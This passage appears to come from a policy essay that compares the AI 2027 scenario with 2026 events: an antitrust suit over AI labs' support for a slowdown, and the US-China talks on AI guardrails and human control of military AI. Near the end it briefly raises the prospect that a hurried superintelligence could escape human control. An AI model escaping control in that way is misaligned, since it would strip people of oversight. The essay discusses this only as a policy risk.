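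Agreeing to slow down could also be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

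The suit isn't evidence of unilateral slowing or mutual restraint, because an accusation doesn't establish that the companies agreed to anything. But it shows that companies could be sued over an agreement to slow down, a risk that AI 2027 leaves out. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals stop competing because the President orders them to, so they have no private agreement to defend in court. Real companies that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask the government to require it.

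### Washington and Beijing

In AI 2027, China approaches American diplomats in August 2027 without success. The actual US and Chinese governments started talking earlier. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", and China confirmed that there would be a dialogue on AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September.

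The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

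None of this is mutual restraint in AI development. The governments haven't announced a limit on training or research, or a way to verify compliance with one. Even the military commitment, if both keep it, would restrict how they use AI but not how quickly they improve it.

Some supporters of the talks want to keep it that way. MacCarthy and Schonander favor regular exchanges between technical experts about testing models and reducing specific risks, with each country acting in parallel for its own reasons. They reject any bargain in which one side restrains its AI because the other does. They think trust has to come first, and they recall that a 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly because America sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

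Talks that rule out bargaining could help in a stag hunt, though they couldn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. If experts on both sides came to believe that a hurried superintelligence would probably escape control, each government would have less reason to expect the other to race. But the experts would need to discuss loss of control directly, and the suggested starting list of topics concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems.

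Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but both think that if America may need a global treaty, it should stop antagonizing China. American policy is moving both toward and away from this. In the month of the Shenzhen talks, Nvidia stopped its shipments to four Southeast Asian countries because of tighter export rules, which were meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to use American chips there.
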